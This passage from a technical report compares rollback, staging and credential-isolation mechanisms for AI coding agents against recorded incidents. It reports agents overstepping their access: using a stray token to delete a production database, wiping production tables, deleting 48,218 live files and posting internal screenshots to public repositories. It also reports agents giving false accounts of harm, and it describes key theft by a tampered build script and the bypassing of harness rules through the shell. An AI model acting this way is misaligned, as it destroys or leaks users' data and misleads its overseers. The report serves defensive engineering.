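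| It gives the wrong effect class | 17 irreversible effects leaked |
| It has no compensation | 35 effects remained after an abort |

A cautious developer can therefore list more resources than necessary, with some loss of speed. The effect class has no equally safe default. Labelling every call irreversible would prevent leaks, but the agent would get placeholders instead of replies.

Some tools are hard to label. An adapter for a hotel's booking system can identify a call as a booking, but an adapter for a web browser may detect only that the agent clicked a button, which could open a menu or buy a plane ticket. Mohammadi and colleagues' adapter for web pages has no general compensation for clicks.

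The correct label can also change over time. Li and colleagues note that MemTX gives each tool a fixed label, although a company may be able to stop a refund today but not tomorrow, once the bank has settled it.

### What compensation leaves behind

Even a successful compensation can cost money, as with the hotel's cancellation fee, and it can't make people forget a message they have read. Zhu and Wang conclude that compensation is weaker than prevention for payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions.

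Compensation may also fail, for example if the hotel's system is down when Atomix tries to cancel. In a test with 600 transactions, Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of compensation attempts fail, and 43 transactions left effects that were not undone. Atomix reported all 43 correctly, so a person could deal with them. When the team turned this reporting off in a separate run, 36 transactions with leftover effects appeared clean.

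A developer choosing between holding a call and compensating for it later should consider who will see the effect in the meantime. A provisional hotel booking bothers almost nobody, but a message to a thousand customers can only be corrected by sending them another.

### Several outside services can't commit together

A database can make a group of changes take effect at once because it controls all of them, but no single system controls a bank, an airline and an email server. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) aims to give agents the guarantees of a database, but it limits rollback and compensation to effects that are "recoverable", because agents often use outside services that don't support transactions.

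Suppose an Atomix transaction holds a bank transfer and an email telling the recipient about it. Atomix has to release them one after the other at commit. If the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, the transaction is only partly committed. Atomix then stops and records which call went out and which didn't, and a person has to resolve the rest.

Atomix releases held calls in the order the agent made them. If the agent wrote the email before it requested the transfer, the recipient could get a message about money that never arrives. Making the transfer first is safer, because someone can send a missing email later.

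Cordon keeps a record of each call in the outbox, so if a crash interrupts the release, it can still send the calls that hadn't left once it restarts. It resends a call it had already handed to the outside service only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't go through. Otherwise it leaves the call for someone to investigate, because a late payment is usually easier to put right than a double one.

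## Which harms each method undoes, tested against recorded incidents

How much the four mechanisms help depends on what agents get wrong. Zhong and colleagues, who built YoloFS, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were GitHub issues, where users report faults in a program. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws (11). The collection excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

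They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated exploits, and 83 weaknesses not shown to cause harm. They first read 100 reports themselves and defined the categories. An agent then labelled all 290, so they could compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed the agent's output by hand and kept refining the definitions.

The table covers the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports that didn't contain the answer, and one row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

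| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Did the harm reach outside the project folder? | Yes 42% (system files 15%, the user's own files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
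| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with a lot of effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

### How much of this a file rollback could undo

Restoring files could address at most the 83% of cases that involve overwriting or deletion, and it can't undo a leak.

The real share is lower because a method can restore only the files inside its boundary. Even if every leak was among the 42% of cases that reached outside the project, that would leave 25% in which an agent overwrote or deleted something outside it. A mechanism that restores only the project folder could address at most about 58% of the cases. This figure is rough because each row leaves out different reports. Some of the outside damage was hard to foresee. One agent, asked to install an add-on, corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, along with the user's server configurations and access tokens. Another tried to fix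 a missing file and removed the whole set of tools for building programs.

Someone also has to notice the damage in time. 83% of users noticed immediately, but they were looking at real files that had changed or disappeared. With an overlay, the original files are still intact at the review, so the only sign of damage may be a line in a list. Zhong and colleagues point out that deleted code can go unnoticed when the error messages disappear with it.

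The recovery row shows that the user could not fully recover in 40% of the cases with a known outcome. Leaks account for at most 17 of those 40 percentage points, so in at least about 23% of these cases, an agent permanently destroyed data that a rollback might have saved.

Public reports are a biased sample. People can't report harm they never notice, so the 17% figure for leaks is probably too low. But some of the reported leaks are security researchers' demonstrations that never happened to a real user. People are also less likely to report a deleted file they recovered with one Git command, so the share of permanent losses is probably too high. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but nobody can turn these counts into accident rates without knowing how many people use each product and where they tend to complain.

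The study also covers only files, not mistaken emails, payments or changes to remote databases, so the 83% is not a share of all the harm agents do. Four losses later in 2026 help fill this gap, since two of them involved remote databases.

### PocketOS: a deleted database and its backups

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. According to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, PocketOS lost its production database, the live one its customers depend on, on 24 April 2026. In an early news account reproduced in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the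 database. It later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

According to this account, the volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest remaining copy was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and started rebuilding its bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The loss was temporary. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" even for customers who haven't set up their own, and that it restored all the data. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes PocketOS's founder confirming the recovery on 27 April. PocketOS still had a 30-hour outage, according to Mallett's *An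 AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026).

An overlay on the developer's computer, a local snapshot or a branch of the code would not have helped, because the deletion was a network request and changed no local file. The agent could have safely deleted a separate copy of the database, but PocketOS already had a separate test environment, and the agent was able to act outside it because the token it found gave access to the whole account. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easy to grant more access than the work required.

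An adapter like those in Atomix could hold a request to delete a volume, but only if the request went through the adapter. The agent sent this request with `curl`, a general-purpose program for network requests, so the request would have bypassed any adapter written for Railway.

Railway recovered the data from a snapshot that the token couldn't delete. When a person deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, so the person could change their mind. It erased volumes deleted through the API immediately. The same delay would have prevented the outage, and Railway has since added it to the API. The delay is transactional staging by the service itself, and it works whether the request comes from a person, an adapter or `curl`.

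The delay protects volumes but not the data inside them. After reading about the recovery, a customer with a children's education business asked Railway to rescue a database in which someone had run `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, a command that deletes a whole group of tables. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad) was that Railway couldn't help. The volume was intact, the command was a valid instruction to the database, and the customer had set up no backups. The customer had lost the same kind of data as PocketOS, but Railway's safeguards didn't cover deletion by a database command.

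### Production in place of the disposable copy

In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the database of a personal website, with permission to run commands and fix problems. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, retells the developer's Reddit post. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of a database. Prisma can work out a database's intended structure by building it in a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it wipes first. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the address of the production database as the shadow.

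Prisma wiped all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews, then began to rebuild the structure from an outdated set of instructions. Two tables disappeared altogether because they weren't in those instructions. A few minutes later, the agent detected what it had done and told the developer. Much of the data was restored from backups and other sources, but the developer still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

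A shadow database is a disposable copy, so the command would have done no harm with the right address. The agent also had credentials for the real database, and it confused the two. *Production Data Loss* (2026) describes the same mistake with the same command at another project in May, where the result was worse. It reports that nobody had scheduled backups, and that the only manual backup was made after the accident and was empty.

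The website's database was on a remote server, so a file overlay would not have recorded the change. A database branch would have protected it only if the agent did not have the password for the original, because with both passwords it could have entered the wrong address just as easily.

Staging at the command level would have been difficult, because "diff" suggests a comparison that changes nothing, and a developer writing an adapter might well have labelled the command harmless. A safeguard in the database would have been more reliable, because it would have received the actual instructions to delete tables, whatever the command was called.

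Database snapshots could have restored the site, though how completely depends on the kind. Railway offers its customers two kinds. A volume backup returns the database to its state when Railway made the backup, so restoring a nightly backup can lose almost a day of data. Point-in-time recovery also saves the database's log of changes, so it can return the database to any moment the log covers, such as the second before Prisma started. Customers have to switch it on before anything goes wrong.

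Even a perfect restore erases any changes people made to the database after the accident, such as a review a customer left five minutes later. An overlay or branch avoids this because the agent's changes stay separate from everyone else's until the merge.

### 48,218 files behind 614 links

The September case shows how a copy can fail to be separate from the original. A developer asked Claude Code to do several jobs on software for analysing historical stock-option prices, including refreshing a mirror, a second copy of the project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the mirror as a testing environment. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the most detailed account. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the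 old mirror first.

The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. If `mirror\data` is a junction to `project\data`, a program can safely delete the mirror by removing the link. The agent's script instead opened each link as if it were a folder and deleted the live project's files.

The script's log lists 55,550 deleted files, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project. The deletion took 103 seconds, so the developer had little chance to notice and stop it. The agent reported the damage only after the script had finished.

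These figures come from the developer alone. Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed them independently, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the original Reddit post is gone. But the mechanism is plausible, and the numbers in the log add up.

Whether an overlay would have protected the live files depends on what it covered. If it had covered only the mirror, the script would have followed the junctions out of it and deleted the live files. If it had covered the whole disk and the script had run inside the merged view, each link would have led to the overlay's version of the live project. The live files would have stayed intact, and the review would have listed 48,218 deletions in a folder that the task had no reason to touch. AgentFS instead makes nearly everything outside the project read-only. But OverlayFS and YoloFS run on Linux, and this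 developer used Windows. Antipov adds that Claude Code's own sandbox doesn't work on Windows either, unless the user installs WSL2, a Linux environment.

Claude Code's checkpoints don't capture deletions by shell commands and scripts, so they would not have restored the files. A snapshot of the project on another disk would have restored them.

Git couldn't undo the damage because the script also damaged the `.git` folder, which held the project's history. Putting the agent on a new branch or in a worktree would have made no difference, since both use that folder. The developer admitted to having no up-to-date copy on a server. Such a copy would have restored the tracked files, but not the price data if Git was set to ignore it.

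Transactional staging would have helped only if it had covered the script's file operations, as Cordon's shadow state is meant to. An adapter for the agent's editing tool would have missed the deletions because the script didn't use that tool.

An agent can also cause damage when it improvises a way to undo an error. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reported that an agent trying to reverse a mistake had wiped a developer's home folder, which it took for a temporary backup. A rollback is safer when a separate program performs it from a record the agent can't change.

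### A television season that an agent probably didn't delete

The loss of a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* in October is useful mainly as a warning about the evidence. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error was to blame and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). On 14 October, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) had relayed a claim by unnamed sources of the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that a production company had let an AI agent into the server holding the season and that the agent had deleted it. TV4 had confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing about an agent.

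Human error is the more likely explanation. TV4 has an interest in how the story is told, but its account follows an investigation, while the account blaming an AI agent depends on anonymous sources. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* included TV4's finding, but its headline attributed the deletion to an agent, so a count of agent incidents based on headlines would include this one.

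The raw footage survived, but hundreds of days of editing did not, and the premiere moved to 2027. TV4's programme director blamed a failed backup.

If a person deleted the season directly on the server, an overlay or a branch for agents would not have helped, because each protects the original only from those who work inside the copy. A snapshot and a delay before deletion both work no matter who makes the mistake. But a snapshot helps only if it can be restored, and the surest way to check is to restore it periodically to a separate folder.

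Coding tools would have offered little protection for large video files like these. Git handles them badly, and the checkpoints in Copilot's command-line version skip any file over 10 MB.

### Harms and mechanisms compared

In the table, "undone" means the original ends up as if the agent had not acted, including when a mechanism holds a change and the user discards it. Every cell marked "undone" assumes that someone notices the harm while it is still possible to reject the change or return to a snapshot.

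| Harm | Copy-on-write overlay | Snapshot | Branches and patches | Transactional staging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting or deleting project files | Undone | Undone if the snapshot covers changes by shell commands | Undone if Git tracks the files and its history survives | Undone if the changes go through the staging system |
| Overwriting or deleting files elsewhere on the computer | Undone if the overlay covers them | Undone if the snapshot covers them | Undone if the agent works on a separate machine | Undone if the changes go through the staging system |
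| Changing or deleting data in a remote database | Not undone | Undone if the database has its own snapshots | Undone if the agent has access only to a database branch | Undone if the database holds the changes for approval |
| Deleting a database's storage volume | Not undone | Undone if the agent can't delete the snapshot too | Undone if the agent's copy has its own volume and credentials | Undone if the host delays the deletion |
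| Sending an email or a payment | Not undone | Not undone | Not undone | Undone if the system is still holding it |
| Sending a secret to someone else | Not undone | Not undone | Not undone | Undone if the system is still holding the message |

Many of the conditions concern credentials and coverage rather than the mechanism itself. In the two database accidents, the agent had access to the original, and in the September case the links gave it that access. A user who sets up a copy for an agent should therefore also check which passwords, tokens and links would let the agent reach anything outside the copy.

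The table also suggests combining mechanisms. An overlay over the whole disk undoes most damage to files, and a database needs its own snapshots or branches. Emails and payments need staging, but secrets can also leak through routes that no staging system covers.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls appear irreversible, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 calls in its sample. The researchers drew the sample at random from calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. They had Claude classify each call from its context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. Sending an email to a customer counted as irreversible.

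At a rate of 0.8%, a session with 200 calls would include 200 × 0.008 = 1.6 irreversible ones on average. If each call were independent of the others, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.008)²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

So about four out of five such sessions would contain an action that nobody could take back.

But the calls aren't independent, because irreversible ones cluster in certain kinds of work. An agent that answers customers' emails sends one message after another, while an agent that repairs code may never send any. If all the irreversible calls fell in 5% of sessions, those sessions would average 32 each. The overall average would still be 1.6, but the chance that a given session contains an irreversible call would be at most 5% instead of 80%.

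Anthropic can't tell which picture is closer to the truth, because it has no reliable way to group API calls into sessions. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of it, and a coding agent may edit files dozens of times to finish one task. The proportion of agents that sometimes do something irreversible could therefore be much higher than 0.8%.

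The labels are uncertain too. Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the calls because of customers' privacy, although they checked the method against internal data where possible. Claude couldn't reliably distinguish real actions from tests, and the company believes many of the riskiest-looking calls were security evaluations. The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026 and includes only agents running on Anthropic's models.

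More fundamentally, a call's wording doesn't determine whether anyone can undo it. Until late April 2026, Railway carried out a `volumeDelete` request immediately. A week later, customers had 48 hours to cancel the same request. The commands in the July and September accidents might also have counted as reversible, since one appeared to compare two database structures and the other to clear out a mirror that the agent was about to rebuild. The estimate therefore counts actions that are irreversible when they go as planned, such as sending emails, better than it counts ordinary actions that go wrong.

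If the estimate is roughly right, it supports a mixed design in which most calls run freely on a copy and a person approves only the irreversible ones. An average 200-call session would then need one or two approvals instead of 200. But the system has to recognise which calls to hold. If it wrongly held 5% of the 198 or so reversible calls, the user would get about ten unnecessary prompts along with the one or two that mattered.

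## Network calls, leaked secrets and other effects that rollback cannot reach

Working on a copy protects the original from changes but does not keep its data confidential. The copy contains the same passwords and customer records. A program can read them without changing anything a diff would show, then send them out in a single network request. Rolling back files therefore could not have helped with the 17% of Zhong and colleagues' cases that were leaks.

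Even an ordinary read can send a secret off the machine. Most models run on a provider's servers, and the harness sends the result of each tool call there so the model can continue. If an agent prints a settings file to look up a port number, any password in the file goes to the provider, and the harness may also save it in the session's transcript. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed live passwords over ten sessions by reading whole configuration files. When it couldn't find its configuration file, it read all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that the system passes to running programs, often including passwords.

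### A stolen key and a successful rollback

Suppose the tampered library from the `cargo build` example runs in an overlay that covers the whole disk but doesn't restrict reads or network access.

| Time | Event | Original files | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent starts work in the overlay | Unchanged | Nothing |
| 10:05 | A build script reads the user's SSH key | Unchanged | Nothing |
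| 10:05 | The script sends the key to a server | Unchanged | The key |
| 10:06 | The script edits the shell configuration in the overlay | Unchanged | The key |
| 10:30 | The user sees the edit in the diff and aborts | Unchanged | The key |
| 11:15 | The user revokes the key | Unchanged | A useless key, and anything taken since 10:05 |

The abort discards the edit and the tampered library, and the original files are as they were at 10:00. But the attacker could log in to the user's servers for 70 minutes, 45 of them after the abort. The user found out only because the script edited a file. If the script had just read and sent the key, the diff would have shown a normal build.

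Three jobs remain after the rollback:

1. Revoke the key. An SSH key has a private half, which the script stole, and a public half, which servers store so that they can recognise the owner. The user has to remove the public half from every server and account that accepts it, and then create a new pair. Deleting the private half from the user's own machine has no effect on the attacker's copy.
2. Search the logs. The servers' login records from 10:05 onwards may show whether anyone used the key. An intruder may also have created another account or added another key, which would still work after the user revokes the first one.
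3. Tell the people affected. These could be colleagues who share the servers, or customers whose data were on them.

The first job is often larger than it looks, because the user may not know which secrets the script read and must assume it took every one within reach. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) includes an analysis of machines compromised in a 2025 attack on software packages. Of these machines, 44% held more than ten secrets and 5% held over 100. Most of the machines were shared build servers rather than personal computers.

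Aborting can also make an attack harder to investigate, because it discards the tampered library and any traces the script left. In YoloFS, it clears the journal too. A user who suspects an attack should save a copy of the session somewhere safe before discarding it.

Many owners never revoke a leaked key. GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for secrets and checks which ones work. Of the keys it confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. Among keys found in later years, 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025 were still valid. Most owners who revoke a key therefore seem to do so fairly soon, and few others do so later. GitGuardian says owners leave keys active because replacing one can break a live system that depends on it.

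GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, notes that a working key isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may give access to very little. Many owners may also not know about the leak, whereas someone who catches an attack during a review would probably act faster. Still, the figures show that leaked keys seldom become harmless just with time.

### Other effects outside the boundary

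Leaks are one of several kinds of effect that stay in place after a rollback.

| Effect | What remains after the rollback | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A request that carries data out | The recipient's copy | Revoke any keys in the data and ask the recipient to delete the rest |
| A change to a remote system | The changed records | Restore that system's own backup, or compensate |
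| A message that someone has read | What the reader now knows or has done | Send a correction |
| Money and computing spent | The bill | Ask for a refund, and set a spending limit for next time |
| A secret in a transcript or a provider's logs | The stored text | Delete it where possible, and revoke the secret |

Spending is easy to forget because no single call looks harmful. If each attempt at a task costs €3 in model fees, an agent that makes ten attempts and keeps only the last has still spent €30. Rented servers can cost much more. If an agent starts a cloud server at €2 an hour and then returns to an earlier snapshot, the server will have cost €1,440 after 30 days unless someone shuts it down. A spending limit at the cloud company works even if the agent has no record of what it started.

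A file that looks harmless in the review can also cause damage after the merge, when something uses it outside the copy. And every mechanism here assumes that the boundary holds, which becomes less safe to assume as agents get better at finding flaws in software.

### How coding agents leaked screenshots and source code

In September 2026 researchers at Glow Labs reported that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. Developers had asked the agents to prove that user interface changes worked, which calls for a screenshot in the pull request to help human reviewers. According to *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026), GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through a web browser, while coding agents work from the command line. Some agents therefore put the images in public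 repositories, where anyone could download them.

At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent had to verify a fix to a billing screen. It created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots showing a utility company's billing records. The security team didn't notice, because the agent ran on the developer's laptop and the repository was outside the company's GitHub organisation. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable instruction within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of unreleased features.

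Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5 on a version of Minesweeper. The agent couldn't attach screenshots from the private repository, reasoned that it had to host them elsewhere, and created a public repository. No attacker was involved, and none of the agents needed to steal a password.

Rejecting the pull request or discarding the branch would have left the public repositories online. A reviewer would have seen nothing wrong in the code or the screenshots. To catch the leak, they would have had to check where the images were stored.

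In a July 2026 case, the harness itself leaked the data. The security researcher cereblab analysed the network traffic of Grok Build, a coding agent from SpaceXAI, in *What xAI Grok Build CLI actually sends to xAI*. In one test, described in CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and open no files. Grok Build still uploaded the whole repository to cloud storage, including Git history that contained keys deleted months earlier.

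虎嗅网's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports another test, on a 12 GB repository. The model needed 192 KB of data, but Grok Build uploaded 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much. Turning off the setting that let the company use the data to improve its models didn't stop the upload. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* reports that an API key and a database password the researcher had planted in a `.env` file appeared unaltered in the traffic.

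Neither an overlay nor approval of each tool call would have prevented the upload, because it didn't depend on a tool call. SpaceXAI stopped the uploads with a switch on its own servers. Elon Musk promised to delete all the data users had already uploaded, but CBINEWS notes that nobody outside the company can verify the deletion. A developer whose repository contained a working key should therefore replace the key, regardless of what the company has deleted.

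The deleted keys in this case also show a drawback of reversibility. Git keeps old versions so that people can return to them, which means a password removed today is still in yesterday's version. Snapshots also preserve deleted secrets. A system that can restore more of its past keeps more copies of a secret, and anyone who obtains the history obtains all of those copies.

### Approvals that stored passwords

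When a user approves a command in Claude Code with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves that choice in the project folder, in `.claude/settings.local.json`, according to Anthropic's documentation. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how this can leak a password. When a user asks the agent to look something up in a test database, the agent may propose a command that includes the database password. If the user approves it permanently, Claude Code saves the exact command, password included, and the file can end up in a Git commit and on GitHub.

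The security company Apiiro examined 104,185 copies of these files in public GitHub repositories and found 1,379 real secrets in 1,122 of the copies, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports another 1,160 in Git histories, shared settings files and chat transcripts. The total was 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Apiiro didn't try to log in with the secrets, so some may no longer have worked.

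Only about 1% of the files contained a secret, but the risk grew with use. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files over 8 KB held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Files usually grow long because the user has approved many commands. Newer models don't solve the problem, because the harness saves the approvals, and Apiiro reproduced the problem with recent models. Apiiro examined 16 coding agents and found this default only in Claude Code.

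A smaller scan had found the same problem months earlier. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a search of about 46,500 published software packages. The settings file appeared in 428 of them, and 33 of those files held live credentials. IT Post reports that in November the head of Claude Code responded to Apiiro's findings by saying that Anthropic was considering a way to remove secrets from saved approvals.

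A reviewer could have caught many of these leaks, because the settings file appears in a diff if Git tracks it. But the file looks like routine configuration, so a reviewer may overlook it, and deleting the password in a later commit does not remove it from the Git history.

### Access rules based on paths

YoloFS saves a different kind of approval. A rule names a file or folder and what the agent may do with it, so it contains no command and no password. There are five policies:

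| Policy | Reading and running files | Changing files |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write-ask | Allowed | The user decides |
| Read-only | Allowed | Blocked |
| Ask | The user decides | The user decides |
| Deny | Blocked | Blocked |

Each path follows the rule of the nearest folder above it unless it has a rule of its own. For example, a user could set the home folder to "ask", the `.ssh` folder inside it to "deny", and the file `.ssh/known_hosts` to "read-only". Git could then read `known_hosts`, which lists the servers the user has connected to, but no program could read the private key in the same folder.

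Under "ask", the program waits for the user's decision, as in the `cargo build` example. The user can allow or deny the access once, or save a rule to avoid being asked again. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the access so the agent can carry on without it. The user can change the rules at any point in a session, whereas some common sandboxes require a restart to change the list of accessible folders.

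Zhong and colleagues tested whether these rules interrupt people less than command approval does. They used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Some files were inside the project and others outside it, and some tasks involved links that led out of it. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed and how often it needed a decision from the user.

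| Agent | Tasks completed | Decisions per task, overall | Inside the project | Outside the project | Through a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

YoloFS cut the number of decisions for Claude Code from about 100 to about 45 over the whole set. Nearly all of the reduction came from files inside the project, where YoloFS doesn't need to prompt the user because they can still reject any change at the end.

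Codex did just as well on both counts by running commands in a sandbox and asking only when one had to leave it. Codex shows the user the command, which was up to 330 characters long in these tests, while YoloFS shows the path. A saved approval is also more useful for a path than for a command. When a command edited one file, Codex offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would have allowed the same kind of edit to other files.

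The test measured interruptions, not the quality of decisions. A program answered every question with "allow" and chose "don't ask again" where it could, so the test can't show whether people would refuse a request to read an SSH key.

Path rules also have gaps. In these tests, the agent could use everything in the project without asking, so a `.env` file there needs its own stricter rule. A saved rule also applies to every program the agent runs. If a user permanently allows access to the SSH key because Git needs it to upload a branch, a tampered build script can read the key too. The rules cover only files, so YoloFS doesn't limit where a program can send a secret it has read. They also wouldn't have stopped the assistant that read passwords from environment variables.

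### Keeping live credentials out of the copy

Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing* describes the "lethal trifecta" that makes an agent dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them blocks the usual attack. For a coding agent, untrusted content is the hardest to remove because packages, bug reports and web pages all come from strangers. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises users to treat such content as untrusted and to review what the agent does after processing it. But the screenshots leaked without any untrusted content involved, so it is safer to limit outside communication and access to private data.

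The most reliable protection against leaked secrets is to leave live credentials out of the copy. The user can replace them with dummy values, or with keys to a test account that holds nothing valuable. If a script steals one of these, the theft exposes little, and the user has less to revoke.

This breaks any task that requires a login, such as installing a company's private packages, uploading a branch or testing against a real service. An agent may also react to a failed dummy key by looking for a real one, as the agent at PocketOS did when a credential didn't match, so removing one `.env` file is not enough if the agent can read the rest of the disk. OWASP recommends giving an agent only the files it needs for the task, though an agent with too few files may miss code that its change affects.

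Rules set in the harness are a weaker substitute. Anthropic gives sample settings for Claude Code that forbid reading `.env` files and a `secrets` folder or running `curl`. These settings prevent many accidents and take almost no effort to add. But agents can often get around such rules through the shell, for example by printing a forbidden file with `cat`, and many programs besides `curl` can make network requests.

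### A proxy that adds the key

Some work needs a real credential. Patil and colleagues proposed replacing it with a dummy key, or "symbolic credential", before the text reaches the model, so the model's provider never receives the real one. In their design, the code the model writes still runs with a real key, in a container that holds only the key for the service it needs. A tampered library in that container could steal that key but no others.

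A credential proxy closes this gap by keeping the key out of the container altogether. The proxy is a program that all the container's network requests must pass through. Cloudflare, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes how its version works:

1. The agent sends a request to a service, such as the company's code server, without a key.
2. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks which service the request is for.
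3. If there is a rule for that service, the proxy adds the key and forwards the request.
4. The service replies, and the proxy passes the reply back to the agent.

A program inside the sandbox can't send the key to anyone, because the key is never there. The agent's access ends with the session, and the user doesn't have to replace the key.

The agent can still use the key while the session lasts. If the key allows the agent to delete a database, the proxy will forward that request unless a rule forbids it. The key should therefore have as few permissions as possible. Patil and colleagues considered having a model choose the permissions for each task, which would adapt to new services, but noted that a list people write in advance gives a stronger guarantee.

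A proxy also takes some work to set up. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy must decrypt each request to add the key. This works only if programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's certificate, and some don't. Services that authenticate in other ways, including many databases and SSH servers, need separate handling.

### A short list of permitted destinations

An allowlist blocks all network traffic except to the destinations on it. With one in place, the script in the timeline above would still have read the key at 10:05 but failed to send it to the attacker's server.

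A strict list of allowed addresses usually breaks package installation first. One package can require dozens of others, and some download extra files from a different address during installation. If the list blocks that address, the installation stops halfway, and the agent may spend a long time trying to repair a project that has nothing wrong with it. Agents also lose access to online documentation, which they may need to use a library correctly.

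One solution is to install everything first and then cut off the network, as Codex does in its cloud sessions. This works until the agent needs a package that nobody expected. Setup also remains risky because the network is still open, and the malicious Nx packages ran their script at installation. Any secrets the setup doesn't need should therefore be absent then too. A company can reduce the risk further by running its own package server with approved versions, but someone has to keep it up to date.

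Disposable containers also take time to set up, since each new one needs its tools and packages installed again. Restoring a saved copy of a finished installation is much faster. In Cloudflare's example, starting a sandbox, downloading a small project and installing its packages took 30 seconds, while restoring a backup took two seconds. The backup should also be free of secrets, or every sandbox restored from it will start with them.

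An allowlist does not prevent leaks through the destinations it permits. A coding agent usually needs access to GitHub, where the agents published the 13,000 screenshots. A proxy that reads whole requests could restrict uploads to the company's own repositories. An allowlist would have stopped Grok Build's uploads only if they went to a different address from the one the agent needed to reach its model.

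### Synthetic data and simulated services

If an agent needs a database to test its work, the user can fill it with invented customers instead of real ones, so that a leak reveals nothing about anyone. But invented data are often tidier than real data. If a program fails on surnames with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien, and none of the invented customers has one, the agent's tests pass and the fault appears only after the merge. A developer can add such cases by hand, but only those they think of.

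Removing names from real records is a common compromise. It keeps more of the records' oddities but also some of the risk, because a postcode, a date of birth and a purchase history may still identify a person.

Simulated services can replace real outside services, just as synthetic data can replace real records. A simulated payment service, for instance, accepts the agent's request and returns a realistic reply, but no money moves. The agent can continue working with that reply, whereas a held call returns only a placeholder until commit. Many payment companies offer such a test mode.

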